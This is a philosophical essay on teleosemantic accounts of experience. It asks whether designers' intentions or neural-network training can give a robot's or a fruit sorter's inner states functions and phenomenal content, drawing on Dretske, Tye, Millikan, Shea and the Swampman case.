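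Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that ahistorical theories face a dilemma of their own. They all require the mechanisms that produce or use a state to have certain dispositions. On Schroeder's account, for instance, S represents red only if some mechanism would change S whenever it failed to correspond to something red. Whether the mechanism would do so depends on the rest of the body and on the surroundings. If we hold these as they actually are, states lose their content too easily. A blindfold prevents the visual system from correcting anything, yet a blindfolded person can still hallucinate a red patch. On Nanay's account, if an animal lives in a sheltered breeding programme where nothing it does affects its fitness, the states that guide it as it walks to the trough and eats would represent nothing.

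Alternatively, we could consider what the mechanisms would do under standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because the standard conditions for dissolving sugar don't include cling film, and perhaps the blindfold is like the film. But the standard conditions for a visual system include working eyes, intact nerves, suitable muscles and enough light. Hundertmark thinks the items on this list are all working as designed, and that design in living things depends on history. Swampman has no such history, so his experiences would again lack content.

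Hundertmark allows that there might be standard conditions that involve no history, but a defender who looked for them would face the difficulties Tye had with optimal conditions. The defender could also say that a state's function depends on what states of its type generally do, but would then have to explain, without mentioning descent, what makes Swampman's state one of that type.

Inverted Earth is a bigger problem for these theories. If functions depend only on how things are now, the traveller's past has no bearing on what S represents. With her lenses in, it helps her that S carries information about green tomatoes, so S might represent green from the first morning. If it does, a representationalist has to say that tomatoes look green to her as soon as she wakes up. To avoid this, the theorist must exclude the lenses as non-standard, and the obvious reason to exclude them is that human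 eyes evolved without them.

### Whether a history can cause anything now

Swampman also raises a difficulty about people with ordinary histories. If Davidson and Swampman each touch a hot stove, the same signals run along their nerves and each pulls back his hand. On Dretske's view, only Davidson is in pain. But then his pain seems to contribute nothing to the movement, since Swampman pulls back just as fast without pain. Peters makes the same point with the mutant and its offspring. He adds that if consciousness made no difference to behaviour, it would be hard to see why it evolved.

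Identical behaviour does not by itself show that a cause had no effect. If two people reach the office at the same moment, one by train and the other by bus, the train still brought the first person there. But Davidson and Swampman have the same nervous processes as well as the same behaviour, and those processes seem to be enough to move a hand.

Dretske's general answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguishes two kinds of cause. When someone presses a switch and a fan starts, the press is the triggering cause. The electrician who wired the switch to the fan rather than the lamp is part of the structuring cause, which explains why pressing the switch starts the fan. Dretske places representation among the structuring causes. A state's electrical and chemical properties make the muscles move, and the fact that the state indicated something in the past explains why a state with those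 properties came to control those muscles. Swampman has the same connection by accident, so his behaviour lacks this explanation even though it looks the same.

This answer works best for learning, where a state's earlier successes strengthened a connection in the same brain that now uses it. In evolution, the successes of an animal's ancestors explain why so many animals have a certain connection, but each animal has it because of the genes it got from its parents. That may be why Dretske, on Laurier's reading, once denied that evolved functions have the explanatory power of learned ones. Since he later based experiences on evolved functions, his best answer covers thoughts but not feelings. If Laurier is right to reject this distinction between learned and evolved functions, the answer extends to pain and explains why states of that type make people withdraw their hands. It would still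 not make the hurting a triggering cause of the withdrawal, although most people suppose it is one.

To explain why consciousness evolved, Dretske can say that natural selection favoured states that indicate features of the environment, and that experience came with the resulting functions. The objection is no reason to prefer Tye's view, because if content depends on what would cause a state in optimal conditions, it also lies partly outside the nerves that move the hand. The traveller's duplicate, whose lenses are always in place, reaches for the same tomato as the traveller, whatever colour it looks to her.

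## Functions from designers' intentions

Like Swampman, a robot has no ancestors, but it does have designers. Suppose engineers build a tomato-picking robot with a circuit for detecting red. The circuit goes into state R when the robot's camera points at something red in daylight, and R makes the arm reach out. If a state represents red because it has the function of indicating red, and the engineers gave R that function, then perhaps tomatoes look red to the robot.

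The robot would also have to meet the other conditions for experience, and a simple one would not. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Tye compares caterpillars to automatic doors. A caterpillar moves more slowly on whichever side gets more light, so it turns towards the light, and a caterpillar with only one eye circles without ever correcting its course. Tye concludes that caterpillars have no beliefs or desires for their states to inform, and so no experiences. Honeybees do have experiences, in his view. An alfalfa flower hits a bee that lands on it, and bees with no other food learn to avoid this by chewing in from the side. Let us suppose, then, that the robot learns, has something like beliefs, and uses R to form them. The remaining question is whether the engineers' purpose can determine which quality R presents.

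### Natural and conventional functions

Dretske calls thermometers, gauges and pictures conventional representations, because their power to represent rests on people's purposes. People can change or even remove the meaning of such a thing by changing how they use or regard it. Experiences, if they are representations, must be natural ones, whose power to represent does not come from agents who already have intentions. Functions can also be conventional, like a fuel gauge's function of showing the petrol level, or natural, like S's function of indicating red.

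The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a device whose conventional function changes while the device stays the same. A vending machine goes into a certain state when someone inserts an American quarter. For some years, one of Panama's coins had the same size, weight and metal as the quarter. In the United States, the machine makes a mistake if it accepts the Panamanian coin. If a drinks company ships the machine to Panama to accept the local coin, the machine makes a mistake when it accepts a quarter.

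Some of a device's content doesn't come from its makers, however. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, says Dretske thinks that an ordinary compass already has a simple kind of original content, because its needle indicates north whether or not anyone wants it to. Likewise, R correlates with red surfaces in daylight, whatever the engineers think. But a correlation can't be wrong, so R's occurring in front of a white wall under a red lamp is a mistake only because of the engineers' purpose.

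Dretske did not think that functions from designers' intentions were enough to give a machine a mind. In 1985 he wrote that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to rational agents. If a symbol gets its meaning only from our purposes, he argued, that meaning is irrelevant to what the machine does with the symbol. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, similarly denies that computers deal with numerical information in the true sense, because symbols must have some relevance for whatever manipulates them. In correspondence with Dennett, however, he said that we could in principle create an artifact that acquired original content, though not one that had it at the moment of creation.

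### How an intention can pass on a function

Millikan draws no such line between organs and artifacts. Millikan defines functions so that organs, learned behaviours, words and artifacts all have them in the same sense. She also argues that conscious intentions have functions, which match their contents. The intention to fetch water, for instance, has the function of making the person fetch water. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, she adds that a new thing can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. Together, these claims explain how an engineer could give a circuit a function:

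1. Natural selection and learning favoured the human capacity to form intentions, because people who had it tended to bring about what they intended.
2. An engineer's intention to build a detector of red therefore has the function of bringing such a detector into existence.
3. The intention produces the circuit, so the circuit derives the function of detecting red from it.

This is a derived function, since the circuit has it only because someone intended it. A bee dance of a new length also gets its content from the mechanism that produced it, but that mechanism spread because earlier dances led bees to nectar. An intention, by contrast, can aim at something nobody has achieved. Suppose a team sets out to build a ghost detector, and the result responds only to cold draughts. On Millikan's account, the device presumably has the function of detecting ghosts and always fails to perform it.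 That is a reasonable description of the device, but it would be absurd to conclude that a robot containing it experiences a ghost whenever there is a cold draught.

A representationalist who wants designers to supply phenomenal content should therefore require that the part actually indicates the property in ordinary use. The designers' intention would then only select one of the properties the part already indicates.

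### Whether the robot's content is borrowed

Even with this restriction, one might argue that designers are the wrong source:

1. The phenomenal content of an experience must belong to the system that has the experience.
2. A function that depends on someone's intentions is borrowed from that person.
3. If a function is borrowed, so is any content that it supplies.
4. Designers' intentions therefore cannot supply phenomenal content.

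The first premise is too strong if it means that phenomenal content depends on nothing outside the system. Dretske and Tye both reject that, since they let evolution fix the content of human experience. A weaker reading, that nobody else can change the content merely by changing their mind, seems right. If the robot's owner decides that R will now stand for ripeness, that decision alone should not change how tomatoes look to the robot.

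But the weaker reading excludes only functions that depend on current use. Tye told Marshall that a speedometer's pointer at 60 represents 60 miles an hour because of the instrument's original design, and would still do so if someone used the instrument for another purpose. He was explaining human senses, not making a claim about machines. Still, if original design fixes the content of R, the owner cannot change that content now, just as he cannot change his ancestors' lives. Dretske would presumably disagree about the speedometer, since he thinks a new use can give an artifact a new meaning.

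Dennett objects to the idea that only machines borrow their content. He imagines a person who wants to live until the year 2401 and builds a robot to guard the capsule where she hibernates. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and it may take up projects she would have hated. Dennett argues that if all the robot's content is borrowed, then so is ours, because natural selection built our bodies to preserve genes much as she built the robot to preserve her.

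Dretske can reply that natural selection has no intentions, which Dennett accepts, so human functions don't come from anything that already has content. This difference is real, but it is not yet clear why it matters. A fire's heat isn't borrowed just because someone lit it with a hot match. Dretske also complains that designers' purposes are irrelevant, since the circuit would behave in the same way if the engineers had had a different purpose. But if that makes designed functions irrelevant, evolved functions are irrelevant too, because Swampman behaves as Davidson did without sharing his history.

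Dretske's account of structuring causes gives him a better answer. In evolution and learning, a state comes to control movement because it indicates something. But R controls the arm because an engineer *believed* that it indicated red. If she had been wrong, and the circuit had responded to warmth, she would still have connected it to the arm. So what R actually indicates does not explain why it controls the arm.

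This answer doesn't apply to every robot. Engineers usually test prototypes and discard the circuits that fail, so the circuit they keep controls the arm partly because it indicated red. The team that built Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned a series of improved versions and could copy whatever one version learned into the next as built-in equipment. A part kept or copied in this way has a history of success as well as a designer, so its function would not depend on the designer's intentions alone.

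### Candy as an ingredient

Designers' intentions already have content, so they also raise the worry about circularity that a teacher's intentions raised for Dretske's learning period. Papineau makes a similar point about language in *Teleosemantics*. If a sentence gets its meaning from the thoughts that speakers associate with it, and those thoughts get theirs from further thoughts, the explanation never ends. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, Dretske (2009) compares a theory of thought to a recipe. A recipe for thought can't include attitudes, even other people's, just as a recipe for candy can't include candy.

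One can reply that the engineers' intentions got their content earlier, from their own functions. Natural selection, which has no content, gave people states with content, and people with such states then gave the circuit a function. Nothing in this sequence is defined in terms of itself. Citizenship can work the same way. A woman may be a citizen because her mother was one, and her mother because her own mother was one, as long as the first citizens got their status in some other way.

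Dretske's comparison doesn't refute this reply. As a boy he tried to make fudge by melting fudge, and he is right that this teaches nobody what fudge is. But if he hadn't ruined it, the result would still have been fudge. The comparison shows that designers can't be part of the basic explanation of content, but what they make may still have content.

For a representationalist, an engineer's intention can fix the phenomenal content of R even if she has never had an experience with that content. On this view, phenomenal content is ordinary content that a state represents in the right manner. An engineer who has been colour-blind from birth can still think about red and intend to build a detector of it, and the manner depends on how R works in the robot. Tomatoes could therefore look red to the robot although nothing has ever looked red to its maker. For Dretske, the engineer would also have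 to give R the function of supplying information to conceptual systems.

### One circuit and two plans

Suppose two teams build identical robots. The first team intends the robot's circuit to detect red, and the second intends it to detect ripeness. In each robot, R occurs 100 times in a day, 90 times because of ripe tomatoes and 10 times because of the red plastic clips that hold up the vines. If the teams' intentions fix R's content, R is correct all 100 times in the first robot and wrong 10 times in the second.

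Judging the two products by their designers' plans is harmless, since the second team has reason to complain about the clips and the first does not. But a representationalist who lets the plans fix phenomenal content must also say that a clip looks red to one robot and somehow ripe to the other, even though the same signals pass through both.

Dretske already accepts that identical creatures can have different experiences if their histories differ. In evolution, those histories differ in what happened to the creatures' ancestors, such as what they ate after entering a certain state. The two teams, however, might have soldered the same parts in the same order and tested them on the same fruit, differing only in what they intended.

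The designers' intentions could also be unclear. The second team might have thought of its target simply as "the ripe red ones". Dennett thinks that when two interpretations of a design are both well supported, no deeper fact decides between them. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021), Millikan traces their disagreement to which is more basic, design or the attribution of beliefs and purposes. Dennett holds that we read designs by treating things as if they had beliefs and purposes, which always leaves some room for interpretation. Millikan holds that design is more basic, and that when we attribute beliefs and purposes we are guessing about its effects. Her view implies that there is a fact about what the team intended, though the team could still have intended something vague.

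On her theory, R's content also depends on the arm that uses it. If both arms put fruit into crates for people to eat, they succeed only when the fruit is ripe. R therefore represents ripe fruit in both robots, even the one whose circuit the first team built to detect red. This makes the plan for the circuit less important, but content still depends on a plan, since the arms get their purposes only from the teams.

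Tye's definition seems to avoid the problem. In daylight, R occurs because something is red, and it would still have occurred if the red thing had been unripe. The second team's hopes make no difference, just as Pautz's detector beeped because of redness even though its builder meant it to warn of radiation. R therefore represents red in both robots, provided the same conditions are optimal for both.

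### Optimal conditions in a specification

Neither natural selection nor individual development designed the circuit, so Cutter and Tye's account of optimal conditions doesn't apply to it. In 1998, Tye proposed that the optimal conditions for creatures without a design are those of the place where they are settled and function well. But for a robot, functioning well seems to mean doing what its makers want, unless it has needs of its own, such as keeping its battery charged.

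The designers' specification might do better. Suppose it requires a clean lens, white light of 500 to 2,000 lux and a temperature between 0 and 40 degrees. None of these conditions refers to what R represents, and the specification stays the same if the robot later spends most of its time under a red lamp.

However, a third team could write a different specification for the same circuit, for a robot that collects white cards backstage under a red lamp, in a room where every surface is white or black. In those conditions, R occurs if and only if, and because, a white surface is in front of the camera, so R represents white in this robot by Tye's definition. If someone takes the robot to the tomato field at noon, the tomatoes cause R and look white to it, while they look red to the robot working beside it. On Tye's definition, then, the robot's experience depends on the lighting its designers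 specify, but not on whether they specify red or ripeness as what it should detect.

The teams specify the light they do because the circuit finds what they want it to find in that light. So although the specification doesn't mention content, the engineers chose it with a content in mind. This need not be circular, for the reason already given about the makers' earlier intentions, but it means that, for robots, Tye's optimal conditions depend on a derived function.

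### A duplicate made on purpose

Suppose engineers scan a living woman and build a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of her. The duplicate is physically identical to her, as Swampman was to Davidson, except that people made it on purpose. When it looks at a tomato, it is in S. But the engineers may never have heard of S, and it isn't clear that intending to copy a whole body gives a purpose to every state the body can be in.

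It would also be disturbing if the designers' intentions settled what a duplicate feels. One team might want its duplicate to see and feel as the woman does, while another might want a stunt double that behaves like her but feels nothing. If both duplicates touch a hot stove, it is hard to accept that their makers' different intentions could leave only the first in pain.

Copying gives the duplicate a better claim to experience. It has S because the woman had S, and she had it because S led her ancestors to ripe fruit. The scanner replaces reproduction, but natural selection still helps to explain why the duplicate has S. Millikan's definition seems to allow this, since it also covers words and customs, which spread when people copy them. The stunt double would then feel pain too, whatever its makers wanted. If engineers instead arranged atoms according to a random list that happened to describe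 a human body, they would have made the body deliberately, but it would have no better claim to experience than Swampman.

Other function theorists could resist this. Neander's 1991 definition of function refers to the selection of the genes that produce an organ, and the duplicate's organs did not grow from genes. Dretske's remark to Dennett implies that an artifact has no original content on its first day. Tye, who now agrees with Dretske about Swampman, told Marshall that Swampman belongs to no species and that nature did not design his states. The duplicate seems to belong to no species either, although Tye could say that nature designed its states indirectly, through the woman. Tye added that something just like a human being might deserve the same place in our moral scheme even if its states were not experiences, but he didn't say why it would deserve that place if it could not feel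 pain.

### Parts that nobody planned

Someone put a circuit in the tomato picker to detect red, but many artificial systems have no such part. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a bank customer, Lucie, a credit score of 550. It has 10 layers of 128 units each, and a training procedure has adjusted the strengths of its roughly 150,000 connections. The bank can tell Lucie that one input number is her count of Twitter followers and that the final number is a credit score. But when she points to a unit in the middle and asks what its output, a number beginning with 13,483, means, the bank replies that it means nothing by itself.

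Cappelen and Dever's example, though not about consciousness, raises a problem for the view that designers' intentions could fix phenomenal content. The bank had a purpose for the network's input and output, but not for that unit. Similarly, a team that trained a network to pick tomatoes might never find out which of the network's inner states, if any, occurred in response to red, so the team could hardly have built that state to detect red. Even if the team intended the network to develop whatever states it needed, that intention would give every unit the same purpose, helping to pick tomatoes, and would not distinguish a state that represents red from one that represents roundness.

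## Functions from training

Training shaped the responses of the units in the middle of the tomato picker's network, though nobody planned them, by adjusting every connection according to how it affected the network's output. Natural selection gave the states of the visual system their functions without anyone intending it, and perhaps training does the same for the inner states of a network.

### How training changes a network

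Suppose a company wants a machine that sorts fruit. People label thousands of photographs "ripe" or "unripe", and engineers set up a network whose connections start with random strengths, which they call weights. A training program then repeats four steps:

1. It feeds a photograph into the network, which produces an output, say 0.2 on a scale from 0 (unripe) to 1 (ripe).
2. It compares the output with the label and calculates the loss, a number that grows with the distance between the two.
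3. For each weight, it calculates how a small change would affect the loss.
4. It changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and goes on to another photograph.

The rule for the last step is

new weight = old weight − step size × slope,

where the slope is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises. Imagine a network with a single weight w, which outputs w whenever the fruit in the photograph is ripe. If the loss is (1 − w)², the slope is −2(1 − w). With w at 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, the loss is 0.64 and the slope is −1.6, so w rises to 0.36. The next step takes it to 0.488. After ten steps it is about 0.91, and the loss is below 0.01. The steps shrink because the slope flattens near the best setting, as *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) points out.

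Engineers call this procedure gradient descent. It also produced AlexNet, an influential 2012 classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. What a network learns depends as much on the training labels as on its design. Cappelen and Dever's imaginary SmartCredit learned from scores that human credit assessors had given to past customers. With other labels, the same program could have learned to guess people's political affiliation.

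### Weights that persist because of what they do

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a form of artificial selection. Weights that reduce errors tend to stay, much as traits that help an animal reproduce tend to spread. They conclude that a configuration of weights has a function, which depends on its role in reducing the loss. However, the temporary patterns of activity that the weights produce are what represent things, not the weights themselves. The two claims are compatible if the weights are like a visual system and the patterns are like the states it enters.

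All the weights that survive training help to reduce the loss, just as all of an animal's organs help it to survive, so to say what a particular state is for, we need to know how it helps. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a network can reduce the loss by tracking something in the world. They cite a network that Li and colleagues trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. The network was never given a board or the rules. Yet a second program, using only the network's internal activity, could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered this activity to match a different board, the network's moves changed accordingly. If this kind of activity became established because tracking the board helped the network to predict moves, then its function might be to track the board.

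Nicholas Shea gives a more exact account of how learning can produce functions. According to Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a system has a "stabilized" function of producing an outcome if one of three processes has systematically stabilised its production of that outcome:

1. Producing the outcome contributed to the evolutionary success of such systems.
2. Producing it contributed, through learning from feedback, to the system's disposition to produce it.
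3. The system is an organism, and producing the outcome helped it to stay alive.

Training would have to count under the second heading. Shea's example is a volunteer who learns to press one key when she sees a certain image because she earns points for it. Pressing that key is now one of her functions, whether or not it ever helped her ancestors. A rat can even acquire a function that harms it if it learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain.

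These functions belong to the outputs of a whole system, so they don't yet give any inner state a content. Shea adds that the system must produce the outcome robustly, in varied circumstances. He then uses the correlations of the system's inner states to explain how it does this. For example, a device moves along a line until it reaches a power source. One inner state correlates with its position and another with its distance from the target, and these correlations explain how it gets there from any starting point. If the device had originally tried targets at random and kept the one where it recharged, reaching that place would be a learned function.

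A trained classifier also seems to meet Dretske's conditions for learning, as Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). A state must correlate with some feature, and the system must learn to produce an output when it is in that state partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets these conditions. So does AlexNet, if some pattern in it correlates with pictures of pandas and training preserves the weights that lead from this pattern to the output "panda". Dretske wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, reasoning that intelligence has to come from learning and that an artificial thing cannot be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising. A network's design is artificial, but the connection between the panda pattern and the output is not part of that design.

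### One network and no rivals

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single network, and no rival network dies out.

One reply is that the random starting weights supply the missing variety. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats gradient descent as a selective force that strengthens the useful patterns among these weights and weakens the others. This is a fair description of part of training, but a useful pattern does not copy itself at the expense of its neighbours, and much of what a finished network does may not correspond to anything in the initial random network.

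A better reply is that animals acquire functions by learning, which doesn't need a population either. Feedback changes what a single bird does. Butlin compares learning with selection, which changes how common a trait is in a population according to how many offspring animals have. Learning instead changes the features of one system according to the feedback its outputs receive. In both processes, a feature remains because of its effects. Rosa Cao likewise holds that the structure of selection-based accounts carries over to learning, and credits Dretske among others with the idea.

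The bird actually ate red pellets and liked them, whereas gradient descent calculates what a change would do and never tries out the changes it rejects. Butlin's comparison leaves out this difference. An etiological function depends on what earlier things actually did, but in the example with a single weight, w rose from 0.2 to 0.36 because of what a larger weight would do.

This difference matters less once training has gone on for a while. The program bases each calculation on how the existing weights affected an actual output, and it repeats the calculation for thousands of photographs. If a weight of 0.9 had begun to cause mistakes, later steps would have reduced it. So the weight stayed near 0.9 partly because of effects it actually had. A weight might have no function when the program first sets it but acquire one by persisting through later steps.

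Another disanalogy is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* raises this as an objection to its own claim that gradient descent is cumulative selection, and Goldstein and Levinstein call it the crucial difference from natural selection. They reply that it has no bearing on theories of content, because both processes give a clear sense of what the system is supposed to do. One can support this reply with the example of the heart. If useful mutations turned out to be slightly more common than chance would predict, nobody would conclude that hearts were not for pumping. Hearts have that function because they remained as a result of pumping, which can be true however the first ones arose.

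### Whether the function belongs to the people who chose the loss

People choose the loss and supply the labels, so one might conclude that any function a network gets from training is only derived, meaning that it depends on those people's intentions.

An experimenter decides when the volunteer earns points and when the rat's lever works, but the resulting functions still belong to the volunteer and the rat. Shea says we can explain a behaviour by the feedback that stabilised it without explaining why that feedback had its effect. The same distinction applies to the fruit sorter. The engineers' intentions explain why the program uses a certain loss, but once it is running, the weights depend only on the labels and the arithmetic. The network will fit the labels even if they don't match what the engineers wanted.

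Shea allows that deliberate design can give a system a function, but he leaves such functions out of his account of where content ultimately comes from. A network has functions from both design and training, and these can differ.

Millikan's theory makes it harder to separate a trained machine's functions from its designers' intentions. According to Shea, she holds that learned behaviours get their functions from the evolved function of the learning mechanism. A baby who learns to recognise a new face acquires a state for tracking that person, because natural selection gave babies a mechanism for learning faces. But the learning mechanism in a fruit sorter is a program that engineers wrote for their own purposes. If learned functions always come from the learning mechanism, the sorter's functions depend on the engineers' intentions. Shea avoids this by holding that feedback can give functions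 directly. He has a reason for this that doesn't depend on machines. Some learning mechanisms, such as the one behind classical conditioning, have only a very general evolved function, roughly that of tracking something useful. This is too general to determine what any particular association is for, but the feedback an animal gets when it acts on the association can determine that.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that Dretske's learning period presupposes a system already organised so that it can come to use an indicator, and therefore cannot explain how a system first comes to represent anything. The explanation isn't circular, though, because the connections a network needs before training have random weights and no content. Wu also requires that an error count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement.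 This is harder for the sorter to meet. During training, the program registers and corrects each mismatch, but once the engineers switch the program off, nothing in the sorter distinguishes its mistakes from its successes.

### What the fruit sorter's state represents

If training can give inner states functions, we still need to know which ones. Correlation alone generally does not determine their content, as Baker, Lange and colleagues point out in *Use and usability* (2026).

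Suppose the company has 10,000 photographs, 5,000 of ripe red fruit and 5,000 of unripe green fruit. An orange lamp lit 100 of the green fruits, and the people who labelled the photographs mistakenly labelled these as ripe. After training, one inner state is active only for the 5,000 ripe fruits and the 100 green ones under the lamp. Call this state S, since it behaves much like the woman's state in the red-lamp example. Whenever S is active, the network outputs "ripe".

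| What S might represent | Present when S is active | Errors | Which view favours this content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ripe fruit | 5,000 of 5,100 | 100 | designers' purposes; Millikan's theory, if the users of the output count |
| a red surface | 5,000 of 5,100 | 100 | none of them |
| long-wavelength light at the sensor | 5,100 of 5,100 | 0 | Dretske's and Neander's theories |
| a fruit labelled "ripe" | 5,100 of 5,100 | 0 | the training objective; Millikan's theory, if only training counts |

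The designers want fruit that people can eat, so by their purposes S is wrong about the 100 green fruits. S is right about them by the training objective, because the loss depends on the label, and the output "ripe" reduced the loss for each of the 100 photographs as it did for the other 5,000. The output "unripe" would have been correct about the fruit but would have increased the loss.

On Dretske's strict definition, S does not indicate red or ripeness, because the probability of either given S is only 5,000/5,100, or about 0.98. In the animals' case, he could exclude the pale fruit at sunset because responding to it never fed any of their ancestors. He can't exclude the photographs taken under the lamp for that reason, since responding to them reduced the loss and so helped to establish S. The long-wavelength light and the label both have a probability of 1 given S. But Dretske also requires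 the correlation to rest on laws, which favours the light over the label. S correlates with the light because of how the camera and the network work, whereas its correlation with the label depends partly on how carefully some people happened to look.

Neander's definition leads to the same answer more directly. A label cannot cause S, because the program uses it only after the network has produced its output. Red surfaces can cause S, but they would be its content only if training favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to them. For 100 of the photographs, responding to the light reduced the loss although nothing red was there. Responding to the light explains all of the successes, including these 100, which responding to red surfaces does not explain, although these were only 2 per cent of the total.

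On Millikan's theory, the content of S depends on which of its consumers we consider. The later layers of the network use S to produce the output, and this could reduce the loss only when someone had labelled the fruit "ripe". If S means that someone labelled the fruit "ripe", it is always wrong when the sorter is at work, because nobody labels the fruit it handles. S could be right only if it meant something like "a fruit that those people would have labelled ripe". If the sorter has an arm that puts fruit into crates, and the company keeps only the sorters whose fruit customers will eat, the relevant consumers of S succeed only when the fruit is ripe, so S represents ripeness. As with the frog, one history fits several descriptions of what the state is for, and here the history also has two stages, training and the company's selection, that support different contents.

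A representationalist can say that the fruit looks red to the sorter only if S represents red, and none of these views gives S that content. It is hard to imagine how something could look labelled. Light at the sensor is a better candidate for the content of an experience, but human colour experience seems to present surfaces rather than light.

Better labels might change this. Suppose the people had noticed the lamp and labelled the 100 green fruits "unripe". The network would then be wrong about 1 per cent of the photographs with S as it is, and further training would favour weights that corrected these mistakes. The network might come to use the background, since a crate under an orange lamp looks orange too. It would then respond to how red the fruit is compared with its surroundings, as human vision does when it adjusts for the light. Dretske and Neander would have good reason to say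 that the new state represented a red surface. So for them the content can depend on how carefully people labelled 100 of the 10,000 photographs.

### Training data as optimal conditions

Cutter and Tye let an individual's development, as well as natural selection, determine which conditions are optimal. If training counts as development, the optimal conditions for the sorter would be those in its training photographs. This describes the conditions without reference to what the state represents, as the designers' specification does for the tomato picker.

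Tye's definition makes long-wavelength light the content of S, since in the training conditions S occurs if and only if, and because, that light reaches the sensor. Red surfaces fail the definition because S sometimes occurs without them. The label meets the "if and only if" condition but does not cause S. Since S represents the light, the sorter made no mistakes about the green fruits.

To get red instead, Tye would have to leave out the photographs taken under the orange lamp. One suggestion is to count only correctly labelled photographs. This description isn't obviously circular, because whether a label is correct depends on the fruit, which someone can cut open and taste, and on what people mean by "ripe", not on what S means. But we would still need a reason why correctly labelled photographs are the optimal ones *for S*, and giving one brings the circularity back. The mistaken labels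 make the orange-lamp photographs bad examples only if S is supposed to represent what the labels describe. If S represents long-wavelength light, the lamp doesn't interfere with it, and a photograph of a green fruit in orange light is as good as any other.

Correct labels are not enough to fix the content of S either. Among the 9,900 correctly labelled photographs, S occurs exactly when the fruit is red, exactly when it is ripe and exactly when long-wavelength light reaches the sensor. Ripeness can be excluded because a ripe fruit affects the camera only through its colour. Tye could exclude the light only if S had the colour constancy that helped him with human vision, but its response to the lamp shows that it does not.

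Real networks also rarely fit their training data as closely as this sorter does. Suppose S had been active for 5,090 of the 5,100 photographs with long-wavelength light, and for 5 of the others. It would then represent none of the candidates by Tye's definition, unless he also excluded the 15 exceptions. The Othello network may be a real example. Some of the 1.7 per cent error may come from the program that read its activity, but if any comes from the network, its states do not covary perfectly with the board even in the game it learned.

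### When the feedback consists of text or approval

The difference between what is rewarded in training and what the designers want also arises outside the fruit example. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that learning from evaluative feedback underlies systems such as language models and game-playing programs, which differ mainly in how much work it takes to generate the feedback. For a language model in the first stage of training, the feedback is the next word in an existing text.

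*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) treats the function of predicting the next word as inadequate for the kind of meaning that can be right or wrong about the world. A wider function, such as producing accurate descriptions, could supply that meaning if something in training favoured accuracy. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that tracking the world may be the best way to predict text about it. This is plausible for a physics textbook, but where people regularly write something false, a network that tracked the truth would predict their words less well than one that tracked what they usually write.

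Later training often uses people's judgements. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a procedure in which a record of these judgements is used to train a second network, the reward model. If people prefer true answers, this could favour states that track the truth. But if they can't tell that an answer is false, they are in the same position as the people who labelled the green fruits, and the training will favour whatever convinces them.

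### A chance-made copy of the weights

Suppose a faulty memory chip fills with random numbers that happen to match the trained sorter's weights exactly. Connected to a camera and an arm, this mechanical Swampman puts the same fruit into the same crates. But no training explains its weights, so on any account that bases functions on history, its state S has no function and doesn't misrepresent the green fruits.

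But if engineers copy the weights on purpose, the new sorter can inherit the old one's functions, as the woman's deliberate duplicate could inherit hers. So two sorters could have identical weights, and only one would have states that represent anything.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend Shea's response to such cases. Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but thinks he can acquire them as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. This response fits the chance-made sorter less well. If engineers run it through the original training, its outputs already fit the labels, so the slope of the loss is close to zero, the weights hardly move, and the sorter learns almost nothing from the feedback. One could say that the feedback still stabilises the weights, since it would correct them if they drifted.

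Cao describes a proposal that would support this, that a trait's function is what it is currently under selection pressure to do, not what past selection favoured. The chance-made sorter would then have functions as soon as its training began. But it would lose them when training ended, because the selection pressure would end too, and the original sorter would lose its functions on the day it started work. Butlin prefers a historical account. He argues that a system that can no longer learn still acts if past learning explains its outputs, and he accepts that Swampman is not an agent at first.

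### From a function to an experience

Even if better labels gave the sorter a state with the function of indicating red, and all the theories agreed on this, the sorter might still have no visual experience of the fruit.

Shea sets consciousness aside and develops his theory for unconscious processes, such as those that guide a person's hand towards a target. He treats it as ordinary for a state to have content without being an experience.

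Dretske's theory raises a more specific obstacle. He ties phenomenal character to systemic functions, which come from evolution, whereas training looks like learning. If training is learning, S could at best be something like the sorter's belief that a fruit is red. Dretske also requires nonconceptual states to be innate, and S is not.

A defender could compare training to evolution instead. Engineers often train one network on a large dataset, copy its weights into many machines and let each machine learn further. Like a newborn animal, each copy has its initial states before it learns anything, so these states might have systemic functions. But the original network acquired the same states by learning. Dretske would then have to say that a fruit could look red to the copy, while the original, with the same weights, could only believe that it was red. One could avoid this by treating the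 original's training as its evolution too. But the training program did the same thing whether we call it learning or evolution, and it is hard to believe that what a machine experiences depends on which word we use.

Tye's earlier theory doesn't distinguish evolved contents from learned ones in this way, so it avoids the problem. But like Dretske, Tye requires an experience to be available to beliefs, desires or other conceptual states. The sorter has no such states, and S leads straight to an output. Butlin argues that a classifier does not even pursue a goal, since its outputs don't affect what it receives next and its training took no account of later consequences. Systems that learn by reinforcement do pursue goals in his sense. A program that learns to play a video game, for instance, may give up points now to reach a position where it can score more later. He calls this minimal agency,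 and a system could have it without anything Tye would count as a belief or a desire.

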